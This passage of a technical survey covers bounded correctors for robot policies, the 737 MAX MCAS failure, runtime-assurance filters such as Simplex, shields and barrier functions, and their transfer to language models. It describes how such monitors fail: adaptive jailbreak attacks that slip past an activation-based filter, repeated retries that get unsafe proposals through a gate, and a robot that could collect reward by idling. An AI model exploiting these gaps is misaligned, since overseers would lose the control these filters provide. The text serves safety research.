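*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses larger base policies trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Such policies tend to fail gradually. A small error takes the robot into a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes a larger error, and so on. A slight adjustment may be enough to bring the robot back on course, so the researchers expected a small corrector making small corrections to suffice.

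Without a limit, a corrector may never learn those adjustments. Its first outputs are close to random, and in a precise task, such as sliding a peg into a hole with 3 millimetres of clearance, random additions can ruin almost every attempt. The reward in these experiments was sparse, meaning that the robot earned it only by completing the task. If no attempt succeeds, the algorithm cannot tell good corrections from bad ones.

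Policy Decorator restricts the corrector so that the robot keeps succeeding. It passes the corrector's raw output through tanh, an S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by a constant α. With α = 0.1, every correction lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A raw output of 0.5 becomes a correction of about 0.046, and a raw output of 5 becomes about 0.09999.

It also phases the corrections in. At each training step, the robot executes the corrected action with probability ε and the base action otherwise. ε rises linearly from 0 to 1 over H steps, so a quarter of the way through, about one action in four includes a correction. Once ε reaches 1, every action includes a correction, and the bound α is the only remaining limit on the corrector.

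Yuan and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot stacked a cube, inserted a peg, turned a faucet or pushed a chair, and the faucets and chairs differed from those in the demonstrations. In the other four, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom opened a door, hammered a nail, turned a pen or moved an object. They used two kinds of base policy and skipped two tasks for one kind because it already succeeded at them more than 99 percent of the time. When the corrector received exact positions instead of camera images, the success rate rose to nearly perfect on all the tasks they tried. A residual policy without the restrictions improved on one kind of base policy in three of six tasks and did poorly with the other kind.

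The researchers tested every combination of the method's parts on the cube task (StackCube) and the chair task (PushChair) to find out which parts mattered. A plain residual policy did not improve the base policy enough. Bounding the corrections was essential, and phasing them in made learning faster, but phasing them in too quickly could make training fail completely.

The researchers also varied α. Values from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to similar success rates on PushChair, as did values from 0.03 to 0.1 on StackCube. Smaller values could lower the final success rate, while larger ones slowed learning. The workable range therefore differs between tasks, and a value in the middle of PushChair's range would be too large for StackCube.

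A value of α means little without knowing the size of the base policy's actions, and a workable α can be about as large as those actions. Yuan and colleagues usually set it close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations and then adjust it slightly. If a typical action is 0.1 and α is also 0.1, the corrector can double the action or almost cancel it.

### Why an action bound is not a trajectory bound

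Suppose one number in the action says how many centimetres the gripper moves to the right. If the base policy proposes 0.40 and α is 0.1, the robot can execute anything between 0.30 and 0.50. If the task needs 0.65, this action bound prevents the corrector from reaching it, no matter how much it is trained.

Suppose the corrector adds 0.1 in the same direction for 100 steps. If the base policy doesn't react, the gripper ends up 10 centimetres further right than it otherwise would have. α alone does not provide a trajectory bound, which would limit that distance. Capped logits have the same weakness over a long answer.

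A real base policy does react, because it receives the robot's new position at every step. Suppose that, without any further correction, a deviation of size $d$ becomes at most $g\,d$ one step later. The deviation after T corrected steps is then at most

$$\alpha\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{T-1})$$

For α = 0.1 centimetres, this gives:

| How the base policy responds to a deviation | g | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 100 steps |
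|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a fifth of it at each step | 0.8 | 0.45 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Leaves it alone | 1 | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| Lets it grow by 5 percent at each step | 1.05 | 1.3 cm | 261 cm |

If the base policy steers back on course, the action bound implies a tight trajectory bound, and the gripper never strays more than half a centimetre however long the task lasts. If the base policy lets errors grow, the trajectory bound soon exceeds the reach of most robot arms. Imitation policies need a corrector because their errors accumulate, so the base policies that stand to gain most are also likely to be the ones for which α guarantees least. To calculate a trajectory bound, a designer would need to know $g$ in every state the corrected robot might reach, including states that never appeared in the demonstrations.

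Small distances can matter a great deal where objects touch. A shift of a few millimetres determines whether the peg enters its hole, and a shift of a centimetre may determine whether a cup stays on the table or falls off.

Policy Decorator caps each coordinate of the correction separately, so the length of the whole correction can reach α times the square root of the number of coordinates. For an action with 24 coordinates and α = 0.1, that limit is 0.49.

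*Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a conditional bound on the correction's total length. Its corrector, BAS-VLA, adjusts the output of a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot actions. BAS-VLA adds $\lambda r$ to each action, where $r$ is the output of a small network and λ is a fixed scale. If the length of $r$ never exceeds ε (here a length, not Policy Decorator's probability), the corrected action lies within λε of the base action. This bound follows in one line from the definition and covers only a single step. It also assumes that $r$ stays within ε, whereas a tanh would enforce a limit.

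The experiments in the same paper show how much a correction can change a robot's behavior while being no larger than a harmless correction. They concern robots that ignore a change of instruction. For example, a robot that has learned to put the milk in the basket may still fetch the milk when told to fetch orange juice. Liu and colleagues trained their corrector on sets of three instructions: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and one with a different object. Training kept the actions for the first two close together and pushed the action for the third at least a set margin away from them.

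In four tasks of this kind, the base model completed the new task in 2.3 percent of 800 runs and the old task in 89 percent. With the corrector, the robot completed the new task in 68.5 percent of runs and never completed the old one. With a random correction of the same size in place of the learned one, it completed the new task in 1.5 percent of runs, about the same as with no correction.

The size of the corrections therefore can't explain the effect. The corrector seems to have redirected a skill the base model already had, since the base model fetched orange juice in 98.5 percent of runs when that was the original task. A corrector trained on bad data might use corrections of the same size to redirect the robot to the wrong object just as effectively. When the new object was cream cheese instead of butter, the robot completed the new task in only 26.5 percent of runs and still completed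 the old one in 56.5 percent. On a physical robot, with 320 trials for each method, success at four kinds of changed instruction rose from 16 to 52 percent.

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, found that a robot's behaviour can change substantially even when the correction to its actions is bounded. They applied Policy Decorator to a simulated task called Avoid, which a robot can complete by 24 distinct routes. The base policy succeeded in 94 percent of attempts overall, and at least 80 percent of the time on each of 20 routes. After correction, the overall success rate rose to 98 percent, but only one route still met the 80 percent threshold, and nearly every attempt took it. The researchers suspect that training favoured the shorter routes.

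How much variety the corrected policy kept depended on the task. In a simple navigation test with four goals, Longhini and colleagues found that keeping the corrections small helped preserve variety. The corrected policy still reached all four goals after the researchers moved them slightly, and two of the four after a larger move. Yuan and colleagues also reported that their corrected policies kept the variety of the originals. On Avoid, an explicit reward for variety raised the number of reliable routes from one to about seven, still far below the base policy's 20. The success rate can rise while alternatives disappear, so a designer who wants the corrected robot to keep them has to test for them.

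### Why small corrections are hard to learn

Even when the right action lies within a tight bound, training may fail to find it. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) traced much of this problem to the critic.

In the usual set-up, the critic receives only the sum of the base action and the correction. If the base action is again 0.40, the critic has to learn that 0.42 leads to success a little more often than 0.38, while base actions in other situations vary over a far wider range. The correction barely changes the critic's input, so the critic's estimate barely changes either, and the corrector gets little guidance.

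The remedy is layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the numbers inside each layer of a network to a common average and spread, so that small differences in the input have more influence on the output. On the peg task, normalising the critic made its estimate roughly twice as sensitive to the correction. At one point in training, the actions with and without the correction overlapped almost completely, but the critic's estimates for them were clearly separate. Normalising the corrector did not help.

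Ma and colleagues also changed the start of training by letting the base policy act alone for 20,000 steps and recording the results for the critic to learn from. Without these recordings, training on the peg task failed entirely. With both changes, the corrector reached 90 percent success on that task about six times faster than Policy Decorator did.

A later study found no benefit in a separate phase of critic training like the one Silver and colleagues had used, and the phase often slowed learning. The two studies used different algorithms, and the later one adds a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration. Because a new corrector always outputs almost exactly zero, this bonus becomes a penalty for predictability that is much larger than the task reward, and the critic learns to estimate the penalty instead of the reward. Removing the bonus during this phase avoided the problem,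 but the critic then learned to estimate a different objective from the one used in the next phase.

With layer normalisation, learning remained stable at every correction scale tested, down to 0.05. Poor training may therefore have caused some of the problems seen with tight limits in earlier work. Designers may be able to use tighter limits than Policy Decorator's results suggest, as long as the corrector can still reach the right action.

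### Dropping the bound

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, argue that the right action is often out of reach when the base policy is weak. They started with π0.5, a general-purpose robot model that completed none of their simulated test tasks without further training. They fine-tuned it on a single demonstration of each task and then froze it. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-stage simulated tasks, the base policies succeeded 33.5 percent of the time. The policies often approached the right objects in the right order but fumbled the grasp or the alignment.

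The corrector in their system, MIDAS, receives the base policy's proposal and outputs the action to execute, rather than a correction to add to the proposal. A tanh keeps the action within the robot's permitted range, but nothing keeps it near the proposal. The researchers first train the corrector to copy the base policy, so its actions start close to the proposals. They then use reinforcement learning to train it toward actions the critic rates higher, however far those are from the proposals. They give two reasons for dropping the fixed bound. A single demonstration doesn't guarantee that a good action lies close to the proposal, and a fixed bound allows the same amount of movement in every state, although some states may need far more than others.

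MIDAS raised the success rate on LIBERO-Long to 91.2 percent. On three tasks in simulated kitchens, average success rose from 22.2 to 89.3 percent. Every method failed at a fourth kitchen task, loading a dishwasher and closing it, and the average excludes it. On a physical robot with two arms, average success over two tasks rose from 33.5 to 73.5 percent after about six hours of practice, though each figure is based on only 15 attempts per task.

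The best evidence that MIDAS used its freedom to depart from the base policy's actions comes from one decisive moment in a LIBERO-Long task. Kowshik and colleagues sampled 33 actions from each of several methods and measured their distance from the base policy's actions. Two methods stayed close, at distances of 0.02 and 0.11, and both failed. MIDAS succeeded with a distance of 4.54.

Each proposal covers ten steps of seven numbers, or 70 numbers. If every number could change by up to 0.1, the proposal could move by at most 0.1 × √70, or about 0.84. Moving it by 4.54 would require a bound of at least 0.54, which would let a base action of 0.40 become anything from −0.14 to 0.94. Part of that distance may come from the gripper. If −1 means open and 1 means closed, switching between them is a change of 2, which no small correction can achieve.

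We can't tell how often such large corrections are necessary from one moment in one task, or from the success rates, because the researchers did not report results for the same system with a fixed bound. A rival method, DICE-RL, which discourages departures from the base policy unless the critic rates them as improvements, scored 89.3 percent on LIBERO-Long, nearly as much as MIDAS. It did much worse on one of the kitchen tasks, but Kowshik and colleagues suspect this was because it made less use of its rare successes during training.

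With the extra authority, the corrector made familiar movements reliable but did not give the robot new skills. Swapping the starting positions of two objects, which called for different movements, cut success to zero on five tasks where MIDAS had averaged 88.7 percent. Changing the objects' colours or textures lowered success only to 82 percent.

The results of Policy Decorator and MIDAS are compatible because the two methods started from different base policies. Those for Policy Decorator had learned from 25 or 1,000 demonstrations per task and usually needed only small adjustments, while those for MIDAS had learned from a single demonstration. A tight bound therefore works best on a base policy that is already good, just as a tight limit on KL divergence helps most when a language model is already mostly safe.

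### Correcting only where the base policy is unsure

If some states need large corrections and others need none, a trigger may work better than a uniform bound. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025), the robot executes the base action unchanged when the base policy's uncertainty is below a threshold τ, and adds the correction otherwise. The paper tests two measures of uncertainty, the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations and the disagreement among several base policies about what to do.

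The threshold shrinks during training:

$$\tau = U\,e^{-\text{step}/k}$$

where $U$ is its starting value and $k$ sets how quickly it falls. In one experiment, which involved moving a can, $k$ was 75,000. The threshold then falls to 37 percent of its starting value after 75,000 steps and to less than 2 percent after 300,000. Eventually almost any uncertainty exceeds it, and the corrector may act everywhere. The gate restricts what the corrector tries while it is learning, but not what the finished system does.

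This made learning more efficient, and the method outperformed Policy Decorator in the main tests. Dodeja and colleagues also tried leaving the gate in place. With a constant threshold, the corrected policy could not improve on the base policy's original performance. With a threshold that fell to a fixed minimum, it improved but levelled off at a lower success rate than with one that fell to zero. In these experiments, keeping the gate permanently in place lowered performance, at least when the gate depended on the base policy's own uncertainty.

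The reason may be that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In tests on two sets of kitchen demonstrations that included a lot of aimless activity, a state could lie close to the demonstrations without the base policy having learned anything useful to do there. The corrected policy did no better than the base policy when distance from the demonstrations was the measure. Using disagreement among several policies instead gave better results.

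A safety corrector with such a trigger would have the same blind spot. If the base policy confidently reaches for the wrong object, the trigger doesn't activate and the corrector can't intervene, no matter how well it has learned to recognise the mistake.

### Bounds for learning and bounds for safety

Most of these restrictions exist to help the corrector learn. Policy Decorator's bound ensures that enough attempts succeed, the uncertainty gate fades once it is no longer needed, and MIDAS has no fixed bound because one might have kept the robot from succeeding. *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discourages large corrections without forbidding them. Its corrector finds a similar moment in the robot's past experience and adjusts the action so that the next camera view resembles the one that followed in that earlier run. The basic reward is this resemblance minus a multiple of the correction's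 squared length.

Such a penalty discourages large corrections, since doubling the correction quadruples the penalty. Training will still favour a large correction if it improves resemblance enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is no longer applied after training, so in an unfamiliar state the corrector could output a correction far larger than any it made in training, which a tanh would prevent.

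A robot could collect reward by idling in front of a view that already looked right, and limiting the size of the correction doesn't fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Wu and colleagues therefore added terms that reward progress and movement and penalise standing still.

Nearly all of these studies measure how often the robot completes its task. This success rate is the right measure of whether a corrector has enough authority to be useful, but it reveals little about harm. A robot that stops short of a cup and one that sweeps it off the table both count as failures, so a bound that made the second kind of failure rarer without raising the success rate would appear to have no effect. To test these bounds as safety measures, researchers would have to deliberately train a bad corrector and record collisions, forces and damage under different values of α.

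A hard bound does offer one safety guarantee without any such test. If the base policy never commands a speed above 0.4 metres per second and the corrector can add at most 0.1, the combined command never exceeds 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any quantity that the action sets directly, such as grip force, but not to the robot's position, because a slow arm can still reach a person nearby. Keeping the arm away from that person requires a controller that monitors the robot's position and overrides its actions before it gets too close.

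## Safety filters and limited-authority controllers in engineering

Engineers have two long-established ways to limit an automatic controller. They can set a size limit, which lets a stabilising system act all the time but gives it only a small share of the control movement. Or they can set a trigger, which gives a simple, carefully checked module full control but lets it act only near danger.

### Small, permanent authority

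The Navy helicopter whose stabilising actuators have 10 percent authority is a typical example. The actuators make small adjustments throughout the flight. If a fault drives one of them to its limit, the pilot still has a much larger range of control than the actuator and can cancel the fault's effect by moving the controls the other way.

This protection works only if the pilot notices the fault in time and the limit applies to the actuator's position. A mechanical stop, for example, blocks further movement however many commands the actuator receives. If the limit applies to each command instead, permitted commands can add up to a large movement, just as a robot's small corrections can over many steps.

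### How permitted movements added up on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in those conditions by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first of two fatal crashes.

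MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In the original design, one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees (House Transportation Committee, *Final Committee Report*).

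In its safety analysis, Boeing listed an unwanted movement of 2.5 degrees among the failure scenarios, but KNKT found that it had simulated only 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating did not require the detailed fault analysis that could have exposed the reliance on one sensor. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activation, but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would undo each movement.

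How far the stabiliser could move in total therefore depended on the pilots. If they undo only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, five activations leave the stabiliser 5 degrees out of position, even though no activation has exceeded its limit. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem.

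The trigger was just as weak, because MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any given flight. The day before the first crash, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain switched off the electric stabiliser controls, and the crew landed safely. On the flight after that, on 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times while a different crew tried to counteract it. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

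The pilots had an off switch, but they had to work out that they needed it. Boeing had got permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic".

Boeing had already built a more limited version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation, used at least two sensors and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. After the crashes, Boeing began changing the 737 MAX version to rely on two sensors as well, according to the House Transportation Committee. The software that US regulators approved in November 2020 also allows only one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high. It limits the stabiliser's final position, rather than each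 movement, so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

### Full authority, but only near danger

The Simplex architecture is the classic way to let a checked module take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in use. Engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous.

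*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the whole job, and that it should be simple enough to verify. A delivery drone's safe controller might only hover and land. The high-performance controller's internals can be unavailable, and *ADMITBench* (2026) cites a version for this case called Black-Box Simplex. Anyone who corrects an AI model through a company's interface also lacks access to the model's internals.

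The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. A drone that switches to its landing routine one metre above the ground at full speed will crash, however good the routine is.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, identified conditions under which such a system stays safe regardless of what the main controller does. The main controller must be unable to bypass the gate, the fallback must have its own safety case, and the set of actions the gate permits must contain only safe ones. The chance of a violation is then at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the permitted set is wrong, plus any risk remaining in the fallback's safety case. This holds even if someone replaces the main controller with a malicious one partway through. But the sum grows with time, so if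 the permitted set is wrong once in 10,000 steps, the bound reaches 10 percent after 1,000 steps.

Testing each proposal separately isn't enough. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe proposals, and the main controller makes another proposal whenever the gate rejects one. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since AI agents routinely retry rejected actions.

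Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on what any monitor can achieve with incomplete information. If two situations give the monitor the same input but call for different decisions, its chance of permitting something unsafe in one and its chance of failing to be useful in the other add up to at least 100 percent. In MCAS, for example, a single sensor can give the same high reading when the nose is too high and when the sensor is faulty, so no rule based on that reading alone can push the nose down in the first case and leave it alone in the second. Adding a second sensor makes the two cases distinguishable.

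### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never do X" or "do not do X until Y has happened". The shield monitors the policy's actions and blocks or corrects any that would break the rule (summarised in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, 2026).

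The difficult part is finding actions that break no rule now but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot in a corridor must never run out of power, and every step uses one unit of charge. With 6 units left and the charger 4 steps away, the robot may take one more step away from the charger, which leaves it with 5 units and 5 steps to go. Another step would leave it with 4 units and 6 steps to go. The battery wouldn't be empty yet, but the robot could no longer get back, so the shield has to block that step. To find all such states, a designer can work backwards from the forbidden states, marking every state from which no choice of actions avoids them. This requires a model of how each action changes the state, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

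### Barrier functions and the vehicle approaching a wall

Control barrier functions do the same job for systems that move continuously. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero. In the form given in *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), the filter takes the main controller's proposal $u_{\text{nom}}$ and executes the closest action that respects the limit:

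$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -k\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $k$ is a positive constant that sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. (The general definition allows curves other than the straight line $k\,h$.)

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. Its distance from the wall is $d$, so $h=d-1$. If the vehicle's speed is $u$, then $h$ falls at the rate $u$, and the condition becomes $u\le k(d-1)$. The safe action closest to the proposed one is therefore the proposed speed or $k(d-1)$, whichever is lower.

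With $k=0.5$ per second, the speed limit is 5 metres per second at a distance of 11 metres, 2 metres per second at 5 metres and zero at 1 metre. If the main controller always proposes 3 metres per second, the filter does not change this speed until the vehicle is 7 metres from the wall, and then slows the vehicle more and more as it approaches the 1-metre line. The vehicle never crosses that line, whatever the main controller proposes, even if the controller is designed to hit the wall. The size of the correction is not limited in advance, since a proposal of 50 metres per second at the line would need a correction of 50 metres per second.

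The proof depends on a correct model of the dynamics. If the model omits a slope that adds 0.3 metres per second to the vehicle's forward speed, the vehicle crosses the line and settles 0.4 metres from the wall, where the filter commands it to reverse just fast enough to cancel the effect of the slope. The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the filter updates the speed only every three seconds, a vehicle 11 metres from the wall and moving at the permitted 5 metres per second would cover 15 metres before the next update, so it hits the wall.

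The designer must also know where the unsafe set is. If the wall is glass and the range sensor doesn't detect it, $h$ stays large and the filter never intervenes.

Finally, the correction has to be physically possible. A real vehicle can't change speed instantly, so $h$ must take speed into account as well as distance. With brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the filter had only a tenth of that braking power, the vehicle would need 125 metres. If the main controller could accelerate by 1 m/s² while the filter could subtract only 0.4 m/s², no distance would be enough. The tighter the limit on the size of the correction, the earlier the filter has to intervene, and beyond a certain point it can't guarantee safety.

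### When the dynamics are learned

When the dynamics are unknown, a filter can use a learned model, but the guarantee is weaker. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a conservative policy and let a new policy explore, using the results to train a model of the environment. They measure harm as a number and limit the total for each episode. Before each action, their method adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then switching to the conservative policy. If the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 6, an action with an estimate of 3 goes ahead, but an estimate of 5 makes the conservative policy take over. (The actual calculation gives later harm less weight.) The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the method is more cautious in situations where the model is less certain.

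This is a cumulative budget on harm, whereas the budgets in Anchored Decoding and the Lunar Lander copilot limit the amount of intervention. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within budget in every episode. The proof requires that the true dynamics fall within the model's stated uncertainty, and that the conservative policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that the initial model considers plausible. If its model is correct, the vehicle's filter guarantees that the vehicle never crosses the line. The guarantee from Wendl and colleagues concerns average harm, and it may fail with some small probability even if all the assumptions hold.

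### A classifier in place of the wall

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the transfer of Simplex to language-model agents as an open problem because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware. A language model also has no physical boundary, such as a wall, to define its unsafe set, and no equation for its dynamics that describes how its next sentence will affect the world. Researchers who have tried the transfer have had to find substitutes for both.

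In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use a neural network as the barrier. It reads the language model's activations at layer 20 and scores them as safe or unsafe. They trained it on activations from harmful and harmless answers, and labelled every token of a harmful answer as unsafe because nobody had marked where the harm began. For the dynamics, they used the change in the activation from one token to the next. When the score crosses into the unsafe region, the system solves the same optimisation as for the vehicle and makes the smallest change to the activation's movement that meets the condition.

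They tested it on four models against nine known types of attack and an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. The training data had included examples of the nine known types. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Known attacks, no filter | Known attacks, with filter | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
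| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 24.8 |

The filter worked almost perfectly against known attacks, but its success against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent to poor, and the Gemma result also varied widely between training runs. This was possible because the proof covers only the classifier's score. It shows that a small step moves the activation towards the region that the classifier rates as safe, or keeps it there. If an attacker finds a harmful activation with a safe score, the filter does not correct it. The proof also does not cover the later layers or the random choice of the next token, and Tran and colleagues state that they offer no worst-case guarantee for the text.

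Making the filter more aggressive blocked more attacks but made the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest setting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from about 25 to 3 percent. It also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 29 to 77 percent and lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 56 to 38 percent. Even the normal setting cut this model's score on school mathematics from 25 to 13 percent, although the other three models lost little or nothing.

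In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result, but for a simplified model. They describe a language model as a smooth system in which depth represents time, and they adjust the first token to keep the last token's toxicity score below a threshold by a margin. Their guarantee covers only this idealised model and this score, and only in regions where the adjustment affects the score.

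Singh and colleagues simulated two tokens, each a point on a circle. None of the 150 runs crossed the toxicity threshold, but 1.3 percent entered the safety margin, which the theory rules out. The researchers think the likely cause is that the simulation updates the correction in steps while the proof assumes continuous control. The vehicle that updates its speed every three seconds has the same problem. The proof also assumes that corrections can be as large as necessary. Where the first token has little influence on the score, the required correction grows without bound, and the researchers claim no guarantee if the correction is capped. Capping corrections as an extra precaution can therefore remove the filter's safety guarantee.

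### Filters that look at consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the unsafe set by outcomes in the world. These are collisions and leaving the road in a simulated driving task, and a shopping cart worth more than the user's 50-dollar budget in a simulated shop. The filter is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a simulator supplying the dynamics. It learns to estimate the agent's smallest future margin from failure, assuming the agent does its best to avoid failure from now on. If the estimate falls below zero, the filter replaces the agent's action with its own.

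When the trained fallback did all the driving, it failed in 18.8 percent of runs. A version with direct access to the true positions of the car and the obstacles failed in 13.2 percent, and GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting failed in 59.4 percent. In the shop, which was tested with only eight starting carts, the filter and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven.

The weakest point was the monitor's assessment of its own fallback. The monitor recognised only 56 percent of the actions from which the fallback would have failed to recover. In a Simplex system, engineers would have verified the fallback in advance. Here, the fallback and the estimate of its abilities come from the same training, so an error in one may not show up in the other.

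The researchers also tested a content classifier, retrained for the driving task, that halted the agent when it detected danger. Few of those runs ended in a crash, because the simulation stopped first, but no more of them reached the goal, and a car at speed can't simply halt. Giving the classifier a recovery policy hardly improved the results, because it had learned to detect whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to recover. A monitor therefore has to detect danger while its fallback can still prevent a crash, which is why Pandya and colleagues train the two together.

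In a third task, the filter could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent, but the filter only had to phrase the correct manoeuvre, which the researchers supplied. It intervened at 62 percent of time steps, so a trigger meant for emergencies does not ensure that interventions are rare. If the driver is weak, the filter may end up directing most of its actions.

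### Rules that nobody has to learn

Designers can keep a stronger guarantee for agents that act through software tools, because they can write down which actions are forbidden. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks tool calls that violate a written procedure and advises the agent on how to proceed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A rule can refer to earlier calls, for example by forbidding a refund until the agent has checked the customer's identity. To enforce such a rule, the checker needs only an accurate record of the past and the current state, not a model of the future.

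In tests with five models, agents without the filter executed at least 33 forbidden calls, while agents with it executed none. When agents with the filter were told which rule they had broken, they succeeded at their tasks about as often as agents without it. In a separate test, attacks that insert malicious instructions into the agent's prompt succeeded 57.9 percent of the time without the filter and 5.9 percent with it. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the policy allowed. The proof shows that the checker applies the written policy correctly, but whether the policy forbids everything harmful depends on its writers.

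## Correcting a language model's next-token probabilities

Written rules work for tool calls because an agent has a limited set of tools, but a language model can phrase a harmful answer in too many ways for anyone to list in advance. A corrector can instead change the model's logits just before the system picks each token. Designers tuned the strength of most such correctors by experiment, and few of these correctors have a limit that would hold if their training went wrong.

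### Borrowing the effect of training from small models

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small model before and after fine-tuning and add the difference between the two versions' logits to those of a large untuned model:

$$\tilde s(v)=s_{\text{large}}(v)+\alpha\,\big[s_{\text{tuned}}(v)-s_{\text{untuned}}(v)\big]$$

Here $v$ is a token and α is the strength, which was 1 in the main experiments. Suppose the large model gives a false answer a logit of 6 and a true one 4. If fine-tuning lowered the false answer's logit in the small model by 3 and raised the true one's by 2, the new totals are 3 and 6, and the true answer becomes the more likely of the two. Anything the two small models share, such as grammar, cancels out. The formula comes from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling attributes of text such as toxicity.

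Correcting Llama 2 70B with a pair of seven-billion-parameter models reduced the share of toxic answers on one test from 67 percent to zero. It also raised accuracy on school mathematics from 9.6 to 32 percent, though fine-tuning the large model directly raised it to 51.8 percent. Averaged over five tests, the correction closed 88 percent of the gap between the untuned model and the directly tuned one.

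The formula does not cap the correction. In one experiment, the small model had learned to put four hash symbols before its final answer. More than 99.7 percent of the large model's corrected answers then used that format, although the large model had never seen it in training. As α rose to 2, answers to misleading questions became steadily more truthful, but the share that contained useful information peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because the model more often declined to answer.

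Later methods removed some practical restrictions. The original formula requires all three models to share a vocabulary, whereas *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies it to bytes, so the models can come from different families. *Universal Reasoner* (2025) replaces the pair with a single small module trained on rewards. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small reweighting model on examples of the task.

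### Choosing among the base model's proposals

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the Residual Alignment Model, which multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a small "aligner" model's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the same as adding the aligner's log probabilities to the base model's logits. Training raises the aligner's probability for the desired answers and lowers it for the base model's own answers, so the aligner learns what the base model lacks.

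The sampling method restricts the aligner more than the multiplication does. The base model first draws $n$ candidates by nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 95 percent of the probability. The aligner then weights these candidates, and the system draws one of them. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a 1 percent chance, that word may never become a candidate, and then the aligner can't choose it. The same limit keeps a badly trained aligner from choosing a rare harmful word.

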